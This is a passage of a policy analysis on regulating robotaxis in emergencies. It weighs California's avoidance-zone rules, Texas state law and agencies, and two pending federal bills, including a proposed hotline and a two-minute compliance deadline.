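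Both sides have a point, but about different decisions. A single regulator should judge whether the software is safe enough to drive, because the answer is much the same in Austin and Houston. Local officials should decide where the cars may not go during an emergency, because only they have the information needed to decide. California divides the work roughly this way. The state sets one format and one deadline for avoidance zones, and local emergency officials decide when and where to use them. Companies have to build only one system, and cities can't use the zones as a general ban because each zone lasts only as long as the incident.

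Texas could adopt the California terms without letting cities write their own rules. The legislature could do this in 2027, but state agencies might be able to act sooner. Senate Bill 2807 lets the Public Safety Commission and the board of the motor vehicle department make rules, according to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis*, though it is unclear whether those powers cover a two-minute deadline. In the meantime, Austin could ask Waymo to promise the same terms in writing. The 2017 law probably would not prevent a voluntary agreement, since it is not a regulation, but the city would have little recourse if Waymo broke it.

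### What Congress may do

Congress could settle the dispute for every state. The Chronicle reported that the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would set national safety standards and require companies to report more data, but that parts of it could limit what states and cities may regulate. Austin would benefit from the data and lose little from the limits, since Texas has already taken away most of the city's power over robotaxis. But the limits could weaken the California rules that Texas might otherwise copy.

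The bill does not appear to have become law. On 22 July the US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, was still asking Congress for a voluntary national program that would override state laws on AVs. He also wanted to require safety management systems, which are formal procedures for finding and reducing risks. A company that joined the program might be exempt from some state rules in exchange for closer federal oversight. This could benefit the public, but only if the federal rules on emergencies were as strict as California's.

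Some of California's rules may conflict with federal law. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, suggests that the required two-way voice device could intrude on vehicle design, which NHTSA regulates. It treats avoidance zones as a rule of the road, an area states have traditionally controlled. The zones are therefore probably easier to defend legally.

A second bill, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, deals directly with the problem Austin had. Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, introduced it in July. According to Fischer, it would require a hotline answered within 30 seconds and would give companies two minutes to comply with an avoidance zone, which could last up to 72 hours. NHTSA would have two years to set minimum standards for how the cars behave around first responders, and companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties.

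Mullin presented the bill as building on NHTSA's July letter, and San Francisco's mayor, fire chief and police chief supported it. Fischer's account does not mention Austin, but Austin would gain more from the bill than San Francisco, which already has most of these protections under state law. The bill would give Austin a binding avoidance zone even if the Texas legislature did nothing.

Either bill will lapse if this Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to start again. The Texas legislature meets on 12 January.
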